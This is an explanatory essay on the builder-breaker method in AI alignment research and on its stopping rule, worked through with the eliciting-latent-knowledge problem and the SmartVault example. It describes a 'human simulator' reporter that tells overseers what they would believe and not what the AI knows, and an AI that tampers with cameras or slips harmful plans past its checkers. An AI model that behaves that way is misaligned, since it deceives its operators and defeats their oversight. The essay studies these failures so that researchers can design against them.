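# When builder-breaker alignment research counts a proposal as successful

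## The builder-breaker method and the problem it was made for

Builder-breaker research tests, on paper, proposals for aligning artificial intelligence (AI) before anyone has built the systems they are meant for. One researcher, the builder, proposes a method of training an AI. The breaker, who may be the same person, looks for a failure story, a step-by-step account of how the method could lead to a badly misaligned AI. If the story holds up, the builder repairs or replaces the proposal, and the breaker starts again. A proposal succeeds when nobody, after trying hard, can come up with a plausible failure story for it.

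The method comes from Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on aligning future machine learning systems with human interests. In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) described his research as constantly switching between inventing an alignment algorithm and inventing a believable account of how it would fail. In December of that year, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) recast this process as a game between a builder and a breaker. It applied the game to one problem, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting an AI to report what it knows, even where people cannot check the answer.

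### Alignment and the worst case

Alignment is used here in the narrow sense of Christiano's earlier essay *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, which calls an AI aligned when it is trying to do what its operator wants. An assistant that buys apples because it thinks its operator wants them is aligned, even if the operator wanted something else. Christiano uses “egregious misalignment” for the extreme case, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct its behaviour. A breaker therefore cannot win just by showing that an AI would sometimes misjudge what somebody wanted.

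Most techniques for avoiding egregious misalignment depend on facts nobody yet knows about what neural networks learn, how they behave in unfamiliar situations, and how they change as they grow. Christiano wants a technique that works however those facts turn out, even in the worst case, meaning the hardest situation still judged plausible. Christiano and colleagues also worry that a strategy that relies on AI being unable to outsmart people may stop working soon after AI overtakes people in some important area, with little warning or time to find a replacement.

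This is a much stricter standard than working in practice, and Christiano grants that it may be impossible to meet. He still thinks aiming for it could make research easier. Thinking of one story in which an algorithm fails usually takes less effort than working out how the algorithm would behave, so a researcher can go through many proposals on paper in the time an experimenter needs to build and test one. Researchers can also legitimately use toy cases, because an algorithm that must work everywhere must work in simple and extreme situations, which are the easiest to reason about. An algorithm that holds up against a very wide range of imagined failures also has a fair chance of working in a future that nobody predicted.

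Adam Shimi, replying to the essay, doubted the first of these advantages. He pointed out that the aim is an algorithm that survives every plausible story, and that establishing this would seem to require understanding the algorithm's behaviour. Christiano answered that the speed comes early on, while failures are still easy to find, and that research was a long way from the point where they become hard to find. His answer seems right, but it defends the builder-breaker method only as a fast way to discard bad proposals and doesn't address how quickly anyone could confirm a good one.

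Christiano's intuition that some algorithm could pass is that deceiving and resisting one's operators is so far from what anyone wanted that competent design should exclude it. He compares it with a program that unzips a malicious file and starts sending the user's keystrokes to a stranger, which well-written code should prevent whatever the facts about compression. One commenter objected that such misalignment is the default result of optimizing hard for almost anything, and that nobody can yet write code that avoids it. Christiano agreed that it is a default in the sense that insecure software is, but still thought it was avoidable. He put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25–50%.

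*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* distinguishes several reasons for assuming the worst. One is that an adversary may be searching for weak spots, which makes a rare flaw as dangerous as a common one. Cryptographers assume an eavesdropper on every message for another reason: a scheme that survives constant eavesdropping also works when nobody is listening, while the converse does not hold. Christiano's case for the worst case is mostly of this second kind, so it doesn't require the bad situation to be likely. The same essay also shows a drawback of this approach. The training process is not an adversary, so if it would produce a dangerous model only very rarely, that rarity matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to use it. A worst-case researcher rejects the method anyway, and so may reject methods that would have worked.

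### The SmartVault

Christiano arrived at the ELK problem through his own failure stories. The first proposal in *My research methodology* is plain human feedback, in which an AI predicts what its cameras will show, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI picks the plan whose video rates best. This fails if the AI can covertly gather influence and use it to make the cameras show something pleasing but false. Adding AI assistants to help the raters does not fix the problem if the AI's model of the world contains facts that the assistants cannot reach. Searching for a model of the world that people can understand also fails if the understandable model that predicts best leaves out the things people care about. In each case, the AI has information that would change people's judgment, and people have no way to get it.

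Christiano and colleagues illustrated that gap with an invented example. The SmartVault is a building that holds a diamond, with a camera on the room and many sensors and actuators for stopping thieves. No human can operate all of it, so an AI does. The AI is built around a predictor, which takes the camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People judge samples of this footage, another model learns to imitate their judgments, and the AI searches for the actions whose predicted footage that model rates highest.

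Footage of a safe diamond looks the same as footage of a convincing fake. Scott Alexander gives a crude example in *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), in which a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens and takes the real one. The raters approve, so training pushes the AI towards letting the theft happen again. More cameras would help for a while. Christiano and colleagues think adding them is sensible but don't rely on them, because a more capable AI may find plans that fool every camera. They also think something has gone badly wrong if the owner has to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that runs the vault.

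"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes asking the AI itself. If the predictor correctly forecasts what a tampered camera will show, its computation must account for the tampering, and in that sense the predictor "knows" about it. A reporter, added to the predictor, shares its internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. If the reporter answers "no," the owner can reject the plan without understanding how the tampering would work.

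The reporter is hard to train because people can supply correct answers only for scenes they understand. The obvious approach is to let a weak AI run the vault, have people label what happened, and hope that the reporter keeps answering honestly when the scenes get harder. Two quite different reporters would match those labels perfectly.

To make the difference exact, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend on which, with probabilities for how strongly. The person's net has a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for each point in space that records what is there. The direct translator, the reporter people want, finds the diamond among those points and sets the person's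 variable to match. The human simulator applies the person's reasoning to only the predicted video and the actions, and gives the answer the person would have reached.

Write *z* for the values of the predictor's internal variables, *v* for the video and *a* for the actions. The direct translator computes some function T(*z*), and the human simulator computes H(*v*, *a*). In the training scenes the labeller understood what was going on, so

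T(*z*) = H(*v*, *a*) = the label.

Both reporters therefore have the same loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, and the labels give training no reason to prefer either. Their answers differ when the photograph covers the lens in a way no human would notice. T(*z*) is then "the diamond is gone" and H(*v*, *a*) is "the diamond is there". An owner who relies on the human simulator again has an AI that gains by fooling people. Any labelling error makes this worse, because the human simulator reproduces the error and scores better than the honest reporter. Christiano and colleagues mostly set labelling errors aside because they consider the problem hard enough without them.

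*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* requires the builder to revise or replace a proposal if training might produce the human simulator. The paper does not argue that training would produce it.

### The unaligned benchmark

The owner could avoid these problems by not building a vault that chooses plans nobody can understand. Christiano and colleagues reply that such systems may be very effective, which would give somebody strong reasons to deploy them anyway. So they compare every proposal with an unaligned benchmark, the ordinary way of training an equally capable AI. A proposal is competitive if it costs only a little more than the benchmark. The further aligned AI falls short of the benchmark, the more pressure everyone faces to give up on alignment and accept the risk.

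For ELK, the benchmark consists of a model architecture M, a loss function, and an algorithm that adjusts M to make the loss small. The builder must supply a modified architecture M⁺, which does everything M does and can also answer questions in ordinary language, and a way of training it that uses a similar amount of computation. The trained M⁺ must run in about the same time as the trained M and reach about the same loss when it isn't asked anything. When asked a question, it must never give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another.

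How much extra cost is tolerable is an open question. Christiano and colleagues would ideally like the extra cost to grow more slowly than the cost of the benchmark. Christiano says it matters a great deal whether an aligned system costs 1.01 or 101 times as much, and he expects that only experiments can settle the figure.

The breaker can also defeat a proposal by arguing that it isn't competitive. Suppose the builder proposes that AI assistants teach people everything the predictor has learned, through something like a sped-up version of ordinary science. The breaker can concede that this would work but object that it may take too many resources. Training a model to predict how proteins fold may take far fewer resources than training one that can also explain why a given protein folds as it does, and the same could hold for a model of the whole world. If the breaker makes this plausible,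 the proposal is defeated, and the breaker doesn't have to describe any deception by the assistants.

The demand for competitive methods is itself a pessimistic assumption, since governments or companies might agree to accept slower or more expensive AI. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* treats it as one, and says that much of the reason to seek competitive methods is that they would work with or without such agreements.

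### Forerunners

Computer scientists have long judged algorithms by their worst inputs. A theorist who suspects that a graph algorithm is slow might start with a rough idea of a hard case, such as two dense clusters joined by only two edges, then work out how the algorithm would struggle with it and look for a fix. Christiano sees his own work as similar, but he concedes one large difference. Nobody can write down every fact about a possible world the way the theorist can write down every vertex and edge of a graph. His better precedent is early cryptography, where researchers told informal stories about how someone might learn a secret and only gradually arrived at a formal definition of "learning something about the secret".

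Alternating between the two roles also has a precedent. *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing* (Lynch, 1989) surveyed results showing that networks of computers cannot do certain things. Lynch advised switching between trying to prove a task impossible and trying to find an algorithm for it whenever one gets stuck. She reported that her intuition about which would succeed had been wrong about half the time.

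One of her cases concerns *n* programs that take turns using a resource and coordinate through a single shared variable. Lynch and her colleagues were trying to prove that the variable needs about *n* possible values to ensure that no program is locked out forever. It seemed very unlikely that the programs could share fairly without enough values to register each one's presence. The proofs kept failing, but the reasons for the failures showed what a working algorithm would have to look like, and the group found one that needed only about *n*/2 values. Christiano likewise hopes that failures in the search for a solution can help show why none exists, and the reverse. If similar stories defeat every proposal, he wants to combine them into an account of why alignment might be impossible, which he counts as a second kind of victory.

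Within AI safety, Christiano and colleagues cite a 2015 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky on foreseeable difficulties as related work, and describe themselves as more willing than he is to allow strange counterexamples. They write that the game has a role in their research like that of proof in theoretical fields or experiment in empirical ones. Others have since used the game for different purposes. Demski (2022), in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, regards it as partly just the ordinary method of philosophy and plays it cooperatively, with each role guarding against a different kind of error. He uses it to find words, such as "agent" and "optimization", that keep appearing in the arguments without a clear enough meaning.

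A commenter on *My research methodology* pointed to a relative in programming-language research, counterexample-guided synthesis. The task there is to find an *x* such that P(*x*, *y*) holds for every *y*. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Pick some *x*, and start an empty list of counterexamples.
2. Look for a *y* for which P(*x*, *y*) is false. If there is none, stop.
3. Otherwise add that *y* to the list, find a new *x* that works for everything on the list, and return to step 2.

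The builder-breaker game has the same structure if *x* is an alignment proposal, *y* is a plausible world, and P(*x*, *y*) means "*x* is safe in *y*". Only the second step doesn't carry over, because a computer solver can establish that no failing *y* exists, whereas a human breaker who finds none may just have run out of ideas. Lynch's contest also has a definite end, since a proof or a working algorithm settles it. Without a solver or a proof, builder-breaker players must decide for themselves which failure stories are plausible and how long to keep looking for them, which leaves open the question of what ends the game.

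## How the stopping rule is worded

The stopping rule is the condition under which the search for failures ends and a proposal counts as successful. Christiano and ARC have worded it in several ways, and a proposal could satisfy some versions but not others.

### The published wordings

In *My research methodology*, Christiano aims for a competitive algorithm for which "we can't tell any plausible story" about how it leads to egregious misalignment. He describes the best outcome as a *precise* algorithm for which he still can't tell a failure story. Precision matters because a vague proposal is hard to attack, so when he can't think of a failure story, he fills in more of the algorithm's details, which makes failures easier to see. A proposal does not pass if it survives only because nobody has worked out its details. He also expects the search to involve "some years of trying-and-failing"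 to find a plausible story.

Christiano and colleagues want a training strategy for which they can't think of any counterexamples, "despite trying hard". This wording makes the effort explicit but doesn't specify how much effort is enough or who has to make it. It also replaces the story with a counterexample, which is a test case (a hypothetical way the AI and the world could be) together with the bad behaviour the strategy would produce there. The team expects that it may one day have a strategy with no clear-cut counterexamples, only answers that might or might not be mistakes. It would consider that very promising, but not the end of the work.

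The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered money for meeting an easier version of the rule. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the terms of a contest that closed in February 2022, set a $5,000 prize for any strategy that handled all the counterexamples described so far. The entrant only had to force the breaker to specify something new about the test case, not solve ELK. ARC offered $50,000 for a proposal it had not considered that either seemed sufficiently promising or needed a new idea to break. It offered amounts between these for promising ideas it already knew and for entries that included novel counterexamples, so an entrant could also earn money as a breaker.

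The requirements for a $5,000 prize could get stricter during the contest. If several people submitted similar ideas, ARC might publish the idea with a counterexample, which every later entry then had to address. Even at the start, an entry had to work in a situation with nine listed features at once, or show that some of them were impossible or inconsistent with each other. One feature was that honest translation may take arbitrarily more computation than simulating a person. Another was that, once tampering has happened, there may be no further action that reveals it.

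ARC also partly relaxed the worst-case requirement for entrants, advising them not to worry about predictors that had learned something more complicated than straightforward inference from a model of the world, unless their own training scheme encouraged it. Even a $50,000 entry could therefore have fallen well short of the rule in the ELK report. ARC kept the final decision to itself and admitted that the rules of the game "aren't fully precise".

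### Failures that don't exist and failures nobody has found

The notation from counterexample-guided synthesis helps to separate these versions. The proposal is again *x* and the plausible world *y*, which here includes whatever training happens to find in that world. P(*x*, *y*) now requires *x* to be competitive in *y* as well as safe. Three conditions on *x* are then easy to confuse:

- **No plausible failure exists:** P(*x*, *y*) holds for every *y*.
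- **Nobody has found one:** after trying hard, no breaker can produce a *y* for which P(*x*, *y*) is false.
- **The contest's entry bar:** P(*x*, *y*) holds for every *y* on the current list of counterexamples.

If no failure exists, a breaker can only report one by mistake. But a failure can exist without anybody having found it. Whether a failure exists depends on the proposal and on which worlds are plausible, while finding it also depends on who has looked and for how long. A proposal that passes because nobody has found a failure could therefore fail the next day because somebody had a new idea.

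In his reply to *My research methodology*, Adam Shimi wrote that he had only just understood that Christiano wanted an algorithm for which nobody can think of a plausible failure, rather than one that has no plausible failures. Christiano answered that the difference wouldn't matter until somebody had an algorithm with no known failure story. At that point the game "kind of flips around", and researchers look for a reason why nobody could think of a failure story. If they find a reason, they may have a strong argument for the algorithm's security. If they don't, they keep working on both sides but should start to give applied work more priority. Christiano suspected that an algorithm that got this far would have the right basic shape, especially if its critics were good at thinking of failures.

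Christiano is right that the difference hardly affects the daily search, because a single good counterexample defeats the proposal on either reading. But it does affect what his forecasts mean. His 25–50% is only the chance of finding a strategy that *looks* like it works. Later in the same essay, he defends a 50% "probability of possibility" against people who think any algorithm will be egregiously misaligned under some conditions. Even if they are right, he could still find his strategy if nobody thinks of the conditions under which it fails.

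The order of the quantifiers also matters. Christiano hopes that there is a proposal *x* such that P(*x*, *y*) holds for every plausible world *y*. Showing that for every *y* there is some *x* that works would be much easier. Suppose one training method gives an honest reporter when the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, and another gives one when the predictor makes deductions from axioms. Each world has a method that works, but a developer who can't tell which kind of predictor they have doesn't know which method to use, and neither method passes. The builder could propose a third method that identifies the kind of predictor and then chooses between the two. The breaker would then look for a world in which this method misidentifies the predictor.

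### Five standards for being satisfied

Another commenter on the essay placed Christiano's rule on a scale of five standards, from the least to the most demanding.

| Standard | When the researcher is satisfied |
|---|---|
| Naive alignment | They can tell a story about how the scheme works. |
| Typical-case alignment | They have tried hard to think of failures, and failure still doesn't seem the most likely outcome. |
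| Worst-case alignment | They have tried hard and can't think of any plausible failure. |
| Ordinary paranoia | They have tried hard and can't think of any failure that is logically and physically possible. |
| Security mindset | They can also write out an argument that the scheme won't fail, from concrete premises that are each highly likely and contain no value-laden concepts. |

The commenter expected many AI companies to settle for naive alignment and the better ones, with large and respected safety teams, to reach typical-case alignment. The commenter took worst-case alignment to be Christiano's standard. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older AI safety group, seemed to the commenter to recommend security mindset, which is the only one of the five standards that requires a positive argument that no failure exists. The three standards in the middle of the table depend on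 what a hard search has found.

The commenter then asked what counts as plausible. Christiano's rule would become ordinary paranoia under a loose standard and typical-case alignment under a strict one.

Christiano replied that he didn't see worst-case alignment and ordinary paranoia as very different. He saw no need to draw a firm line on the spectrum of plausibility. He was fine with the most plausible remaining failure becoming gradually less plausible, with the goal of making it "obviously completely implausible". He regarded security mindset as the same method with a much later stopping point. After trying for a while to find a failure story, researchers can ask why such stories seem impossible and try to turn the answer into an argument. The later the stopping point, though, the more he expected experiments to take over from this kind of theory.

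This reply makes sense as advice for a researcher, who only needs to know what to do next. It is less useful to an outsider who wants to know whether a proposal has passed, because that depends on how implausible the best remaining failure story is, and two careful people may disagree.

The reply also doesn't address the commenter's other worry, that the rule could drift towards typical-case alignment. Christiano and colleagues ruled this out later the same year. When they defended the test case in which the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, they wrote that a strategy is not allowed to fail there, "regardless of how likely that is". They added that the test case "isn't logically inconsistent or physically impossible", which is almost the definition of ordinary paranoia. They also argued that Bayes nets are a plausible way to reason about some parts of the world, so plausibility still mattered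 to them. But their working standard seems closer to ordinary paranoia than the phrase "plausible story" suggests.

### Other reasons for assuming the worst

How far-fetched a failure must be before researchers can ignore it depends on why they assumed the worst. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris answers the complaint that a scenario is far-fetched differently for each reason, and his answers imply different stopping points.

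Suppose an unaligned AI proposes plans and ten smart people check them for hidden tricks. Shlegeris expects the AI to find a harmful plan that they miss, however strange such a plan would be. To reassure him, someone would have to show that the AI isn't searching for such a plan, that none exists, or that finding one is too hard for the AI. The checkers' failure to find one is weak evidence that the AI can't, since it may be better at searching.

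If the danger is only that most of the models training could produce happen to be bad, Shlegeris says the two sides should argue about the proportions instead. If half of the possible models were aligned, people would have a 50% chance of surviving, so on this view a single counterexample settles very little.

Some people focus on bad scenarios because they think their work matters most there. Shlegeris supposes that the chance of success, *p*, is a logistic (S-shaped) function of how far alignment progress exceeds the difficulty of the problem. The slope of the curve is then proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 50% and about 0.01 when *p* is 1% or 99%, so a small amount of progress raises *p* about 25 times as much at 50% as at either extreme. Somebody who expects things to go well should therefore prepare for worlds somewhat worse than they expect, but has no reason to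 prepare for the worst imaginable one.

There may also be a long list of unlikely accidents. Shlegeris doesn't think a terrorist is likely to join the people labelling an AI's training data and poison it, but he guesses that about a hundred scenarios are as plausible as that one. He thinks it is probably worth some people's time to eliminate them one by one. This work could stop with a few scenarios left, if together they added little risk.

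Builder-breaker research fits best with the cryptographer's reason for assuming the worst. Working for that reason, Shlegeris would answer the complaint by agreeing that the situation is surprisingly bad and trying to solve it anyway, unless someone convinced him that his assumptions make the problem impossible. A commenter on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* added that the worst case is often far easier to think about than realistic cases, and called it the second-simplest assumption, after assuming that the problem never comes up. This is true in cryptography, where the worst case is an eavesdropper who reads every message, but less true in builder-breaker research, where someone first has to decide which situations are plausible.

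### Ending with a hard case

The cryptographer in Shlegeris's example can finish either by finding a scheme that works despite the eavesdropper or by learning that she has to keep the eavesdropper out by some other means. Christiano and colleagues likewise hope to end with either a solution to ELK that appears to work on paper or a test case that defeats every algorithm they can think of and undermines their intuition that ELK should be possible. In December 2021 they were optimistic about making significant progress towards either within a year.

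A hard case of this kind is a single world *y* in which P(*x*, *y*) is false for every known *x*. It isn't enough that every known proposal has failed, since each may have failed in a different world. When the contest opened, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) could already describe a failure for every training strategy it had thought of, but Christiano and colleagues saw little reason to believe they were stuck. The contest brought ARC closer to a single hard case by requiring entries to handle all nine features at once. If the features are consistent with each other, they describe one world in which every proposal on record fails.

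Even then, the hard case would show only that nobody had found a method that works in it. Proving alignment impossible there would also require ruling out methods nobody has thought of. This is presumably why the ELK report also requires the test case to change the researchers' minds about whether a solution ought to exist. That requirement depends on the researchers' psychology, so a stubbornly optimistic researcher might never consider it met.

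In *My research methodology*, Christiano says he expects either to find a solution or to see clearly why he can't, because researchers in mathematics and theoretical computer science do one or the other surprisingly often. He grants that a few problems resist both, such as P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. He also says that alignment is imprecisely stated, including what makes a story plausible, and that this is a big reason to be more sceptical about it than about other theoretical problems.

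When every proposal looks doomed, Christiano may also add an assumption about the world that he thinks makes alignment possible, and then discard the failure stories that violate it. A proposal then has to handle fewer worlds *y*, but if it passes, it has passed only under that assumption, so somebody also has to check whether the assumption is true. One commenter asked whether it would be legitimate to assume that a particular failure is very unlikely. If so, repeated assumptions of this kind would turn worst-case alignment into typical-case alignment.

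### What happens after a pass

Once an algorithm is precise and has no known failure story, Christiano's next step is to implement it and see how it works. He regards this as, in a sense, the last stage of making the algorithm precise. At best, he expects to have convincing arguments for safety, not a proof, on top of years of failed attempts to break the algorithm, so experiments could still reveal a failure that nobody foresaw. He thinks they would more likely show places where reality doesn't quite match the theory, which researchers would then have to check for failures.

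Some of the argument for a proposal may depend on measurements, such as tests of whether models can learn certain human preferences easily enough. Engineers would also have to write and debug the code, collect the data, and adapt the method to training procedures messier than the idealized benchmark. Christiano expects this applied work to take orders of magnitude more resources than the theory, even if the theory produces a really good algorithm. He doesn't want it to wait until a proposal passes, partly because he thinks there is perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight is coming and that only empirical work will matter.

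In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai asked whether Christiano would want anything more, such as "alignment proofs" modelled on the security proofs of cryptography, before letting such an algorithm become potentially superintelligent. Christiano said he would want a lot of work before anybody used the algorithm where a failure would be catastrophic. Ideally, researchers would prove whichever key properties they could, work out how the system could fail if a key claim were wrong, and run it on inputs chosen to break it. They would also change the training in ways that seem as bad as possible while leaving the argument for alignment intact, then test the resulting system extensively.

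He did not expect proofs to settle the matter even in cryptography. He thought that for almost any practical system with a supposed security proof, a layperson with a background in theory could quickly describe attacks that the proof doesn't rule out.

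## Playing a round: what the breaker must show and what the builder may answer

A proposal has to survive many rounds of the game before anyone needs to think about proofs or deployment. Christiano and colleagues divide a round on ELK into five steps, given here with the moves from their first round:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy. Here, it is to train the reporter on questions people can answer confidently and hope that it stays honest on harder ones.
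2. The breaker proposes a test case in which the strategy might fail. The predictor and the person reason with different Bayes nets.
3. The builder describes the reporter that training should produce in this test case, which is the direct translator.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead, which is the human simulator.
5. The builder may argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible. The builder can ask for more details and look for contradictions among them, or argue that training would produce the direct translator after all.

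If the builder wins the argument in step 5, the breaker has to find another counterexample. If the breaker wins, the builder needs another strategy, but can often go back to step 3 first and describe a better reporter, perhaps using an idea from the breaker's bad one.

The test case can be short. In the first round, the breaker specifies only how the predictor works and how people answer the training questions, because almost nothing else about the world affects whether the strategy works. Step 3 matters because Christiano and colleagues have no general account of what makes a translation between two models of the world correct, so they choose test cases where it is obvious what an honest reporter should do, which makes failures easy to recognize.

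In step 4, the breaker only has to show that training *could* produce the bad reporter, and it is enough that the two reporters have the same loss. But the breaker can't use just any reporter that fits the data. A reporter that answers correctly until 2022 and then says "banana" would fit every label collected before 2022. Christiano and colleagues set such examples aside because they expect realistic training methods to rule them out.

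### What the breaker must show

A wrong answer isn't enough to defeat an ELK proposal, since the AI might be mistaken or might not understand the question. The breaker has to argue for three things:

- **The model understands the question.** It is enough if the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question that clarifies the terms.
- **Its answer is unambiguously wrong.** The question should be about something concrete that people can easily understand, and the situation should not be a borderline case.
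- **It knows that its answer is wrong.** The clearest sign is that it correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while denying that the event happened.

Suppose the SmartVault's predictor forecasts that the camera will show a diamond because a thief will replace the real one with a convincing fake. If the predictor can also predict how people use words like "diamond" and "in the room", it should have the information needed to answer when someone asks whether the diamond is still in the room. A reporter that answers "yes" meets all three conditions.

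A slower theft would make a worse counterexample, because if someone replaced the diamond's carbon atoms one at a time over many years, people might disagree about whether it was still the same diamond. Christiano and colleagues also wouldn't accept a counterexample in which an AI that knows about viruses answers questions from people who think miasma causes flu, because the idea of miasma isn't rich enough for "was there miasma at the party?" to have a clear answer. But a question about identity can have a clearly wrong answer. If somebody secretly swaps a chair for an identical one, it is wrong to say the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it, whatever "the same chair" means.

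The third condition is the hardest to make exact. Christiano and colleagues list signs that together make a strong case that a model knows something, but they don't define knowledge. One sign is that some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact, and that the model gets a lower loss *because* of this. In the SmartVault, this feature could be a pattern of activity that appears when a thief makes the swap and helps the model predict the video. Even if every sign is present, the builder may still argue that the model didn't really know, and then people have to judge whether it did.

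The authors admit that this is unsatisfying, but say it causes little trouble for existing proposals because they fail unambiguously. The human simulator, for example, gives wrong answers to even the simplest questions when the video is misleading. A proposal that failed only on subtle questions would be much harder to judge.

### Better labels

The baseline fails because its labels record only what somebody watching the video would conclude. In the next three strategies, the builder tries to produce labels that the human simulator would get wrong.

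The first proposal is to have a trusted person operate the SmartVault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. Suppose people could think of a hundred flaws in the camera's software. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around flaw 9. An observer thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. A reporter that simulates the observer therefore answers incorrectly, while the direct translator should answer correctly.

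The breaker replies with a reporter that still uses the human Bayes net but reasons better than any particular human. This reporter checks for all hundred flaws and finds the ninth. Perfect inference would take too much computation, so the breaker claims only that the reporter makes the best inference it can from the predicted video. During training, the reporter then goes wrong only when the predictor itself misses the operator's trick. The direct translator goes wrong in those cases too, so no training example favours it any more. After deployment, however, the SmartVault might exploit a fact about transistors that no human knows, corrupting the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless. The reporter would miss this because the human Bayes net doesn't include that fact.

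The builder therefore tries to expand what people know. AI assistants could help the operator run experiments, consider new hypotheses and learn new concepts. Developers might train them by debate or by other methods that split a hard task into parts small enough for people to check. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these methods work and that the assistants describe their findings honestly. The operator can then invent tricks that people couldn't have understood before, and a reporter using the old human model gets the labels for those tricks wrong.

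The new counterexample is that gradient descent, the usual procedure for adjusting a neural network in small steps to reduce its loss, may acquire some kinds of knowledge with fewer resources than science needs. The objection about protein folding from the first section applies here. Within a competitive budget, the assistants may be unable to teach people everything the predictor knows, so the bad reporter can simulate someone with the best understanding the budget allows. The builder may reply that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can. Christiano and colleagues consider this a valid move but don't see how the builder would support it. The builder could ask whether people would discover a given fact by running a given experiment, but the breaker can keep saying "no" without contradicting themselves. Step 5 therefore favours the breaker when the disagreement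 is about something nobody can yet measure.

The builder's last labelling strategy, imitative generalization, uses the efficiency of gradient descent to search for improvements to the human Bayes net. It looks for the change that would let people, with AI assistance, make the best predictions, and it penalizes changes that people find improbable. The operator adopts the improved net and uses it to label the data. This should close the gap between what science can find and what gradient descent can find within the same budget.

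The breaker answers with ontology mismatch. The builder hoped the new net would add facts about transistors while keeping variables such as "diamond" and "robber". But the net that predicts best might have no such variables, or might keep them while changing what they mean. The operator could then predict the video very well but not know how to say whether the diamond was safe.

The builder could still propose that people inspect the new net directly. Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens handing humanity the code that simulates our universe. Discovering the code might have taken tens of thousands of years, but matching its parts to familiar objects might take only a few, and the right match might be obvious once someone found it. Christiano and colleagues still want a description of how people would recognize the right match for *any* net the breaker might propose. Without one,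 the builder still faces the original problem of finding the honest translation, a special case that they call ontology identification.

### One counterexample against a whole class

Each new labelling strategy changes what the person producing the labels knows, and the breaker answers by simulating a better-informed person. Friedl, Ward and colleagues turned this pattern into a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). They describe training with causal influence diagrams, graphs that show how parts of the environment, the AI's decisions and its training score affect each other. In one example, developers train an AI to answer questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine affects the measurements, but the developers can't observe it, so the training score can't depend on it directly.

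The theorem concerns "robustly capable" agents, which choose the policy with the highest expected score under every possible change to the environment's probabilities. Friedl and colleagues prove that any training strategy that does not favour some of these agents over others may produce one that simulates the evaluation process, even if every evaluation during training was correct. An agent that always gives the answer its evaluators would approve does as well as possible by their standard, so its behaviour alone provides no basis for rejecting it.

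The theorem defeats a whole class of strategies, including ones nobody has proposed yet. It doesn't imply that the evaluation simulator is likely, and Friedl and colleagues also show that correct feedback can give an agent an incentive to answer honestly under certain conditions. But in the game, the breaker only needs to show that the simulator is possible, and then the builder must respond.

Researchers still work on training methods that this argument seems to threaten. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model under oversight of varying quality and giving the model that quality as an input. In deployment, developers would ask for the behaviour that suits an ideal evaluator. A breaker could reply that the model may learn to satisfy the best evaluator it encountered in training and then behave much the same way for an ideal one. If training scores only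 the model's outputs, the theorem seems to allow this. The method could still work well in practice, but its builder would need another reason to expect the honest generalization.

### Penalties on the wrong reporter

The theorem leaves room for strategies that look at how a reporter works as well as what it answers. Christiano and colleagues had already turned to these in 2021. They add a regularizer, a term in the loss that penalizes some feature of the reporter:

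total loss = loss on the answers + λ × penalty,

where λ is a positive number that sets how much the penalty matters. Since both reporters have the same loss on error-free labels, training prefers whichever has the smaller penalty, whatever the value of λ.

The builder first penalizes complexity, because the human simulator must contain a whole human model of the world, while the direct translator only needs rules for finding human concepts in the predictor's model. The builder could widen this gap by training a separate reporter for a single question, such as where the diamonds are. The simulator would still need most of the human model to answer it, but the translator would need only a few concepts.

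The breaker replies that the predictor's Bayes net may be very big. As the predictor grows, the human model stays the same size, but the translation can keep getting longer. If the predictor moves from modeling molecules to atoms to fields, the rules for finding "a person in the room" get more and more complicated.

Christiano had described this problem earlier in 2021, in *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*. Specifying the honest reporter requires a map *c* from the AI's model of the world to the human one, while specifying the simulator requires the human model itself. Christiano thought it very plausible that *c* would take longer to specify, since people may have arrived at their own model by searching for simple ones and nothing similar keeps *c* simple. But he admitted that the argument didn't feel solid, because *c* might be simple, or might make the human model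 enough easier to specify to offset its own length.

The builder next proposes penalizing computation time. The human simulator has to reason through the human model to answer even one question, whereas the direct translator might only need to look up what the predictor has already computed. But the lookup gets slower as the predictor grows, so the breaker can try much the same reply.

### A toy example with numbers

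Christiano and colleagues compare the two reporters in a world based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. People see only the number of live cells in each large block, and they explain the counts with a few kinds of object, which are really patterns of cells. The direct translator has to store each pattern cell by cell and check every cell to find one. The human simulator stores only rules for how the objects behave, and its length and running time grow more slowly than the patterns.

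The following numbers are invented to show what this means for the two penalties. Suppose there are five kinds of object, each a pattern of *n* cells, and that the reporters have these costs:

- **Direct translator:** 100 + 5*n* bits to describe, and 50 + 2*n* steps to answer a question.
- **Human simulator:** 1,500 + 20√*n* bits to describe, and 5,000 + 50√*n* steps to answer a question.

| Cells per object (*n*) | Translator's length | Simulator's length | Length penalty selects | Translator's time | Simulator's time | Time penalty selects |
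|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 225 | 1,600 | translator | 100 | 5,250 | translator |
| 400 | 2,100 | 1,900 | simulator | 850 | 6,000 | translator |
| 10,000 | 50,100 | 3,500 | simulator | 20,050 | 10,000 | simulator |

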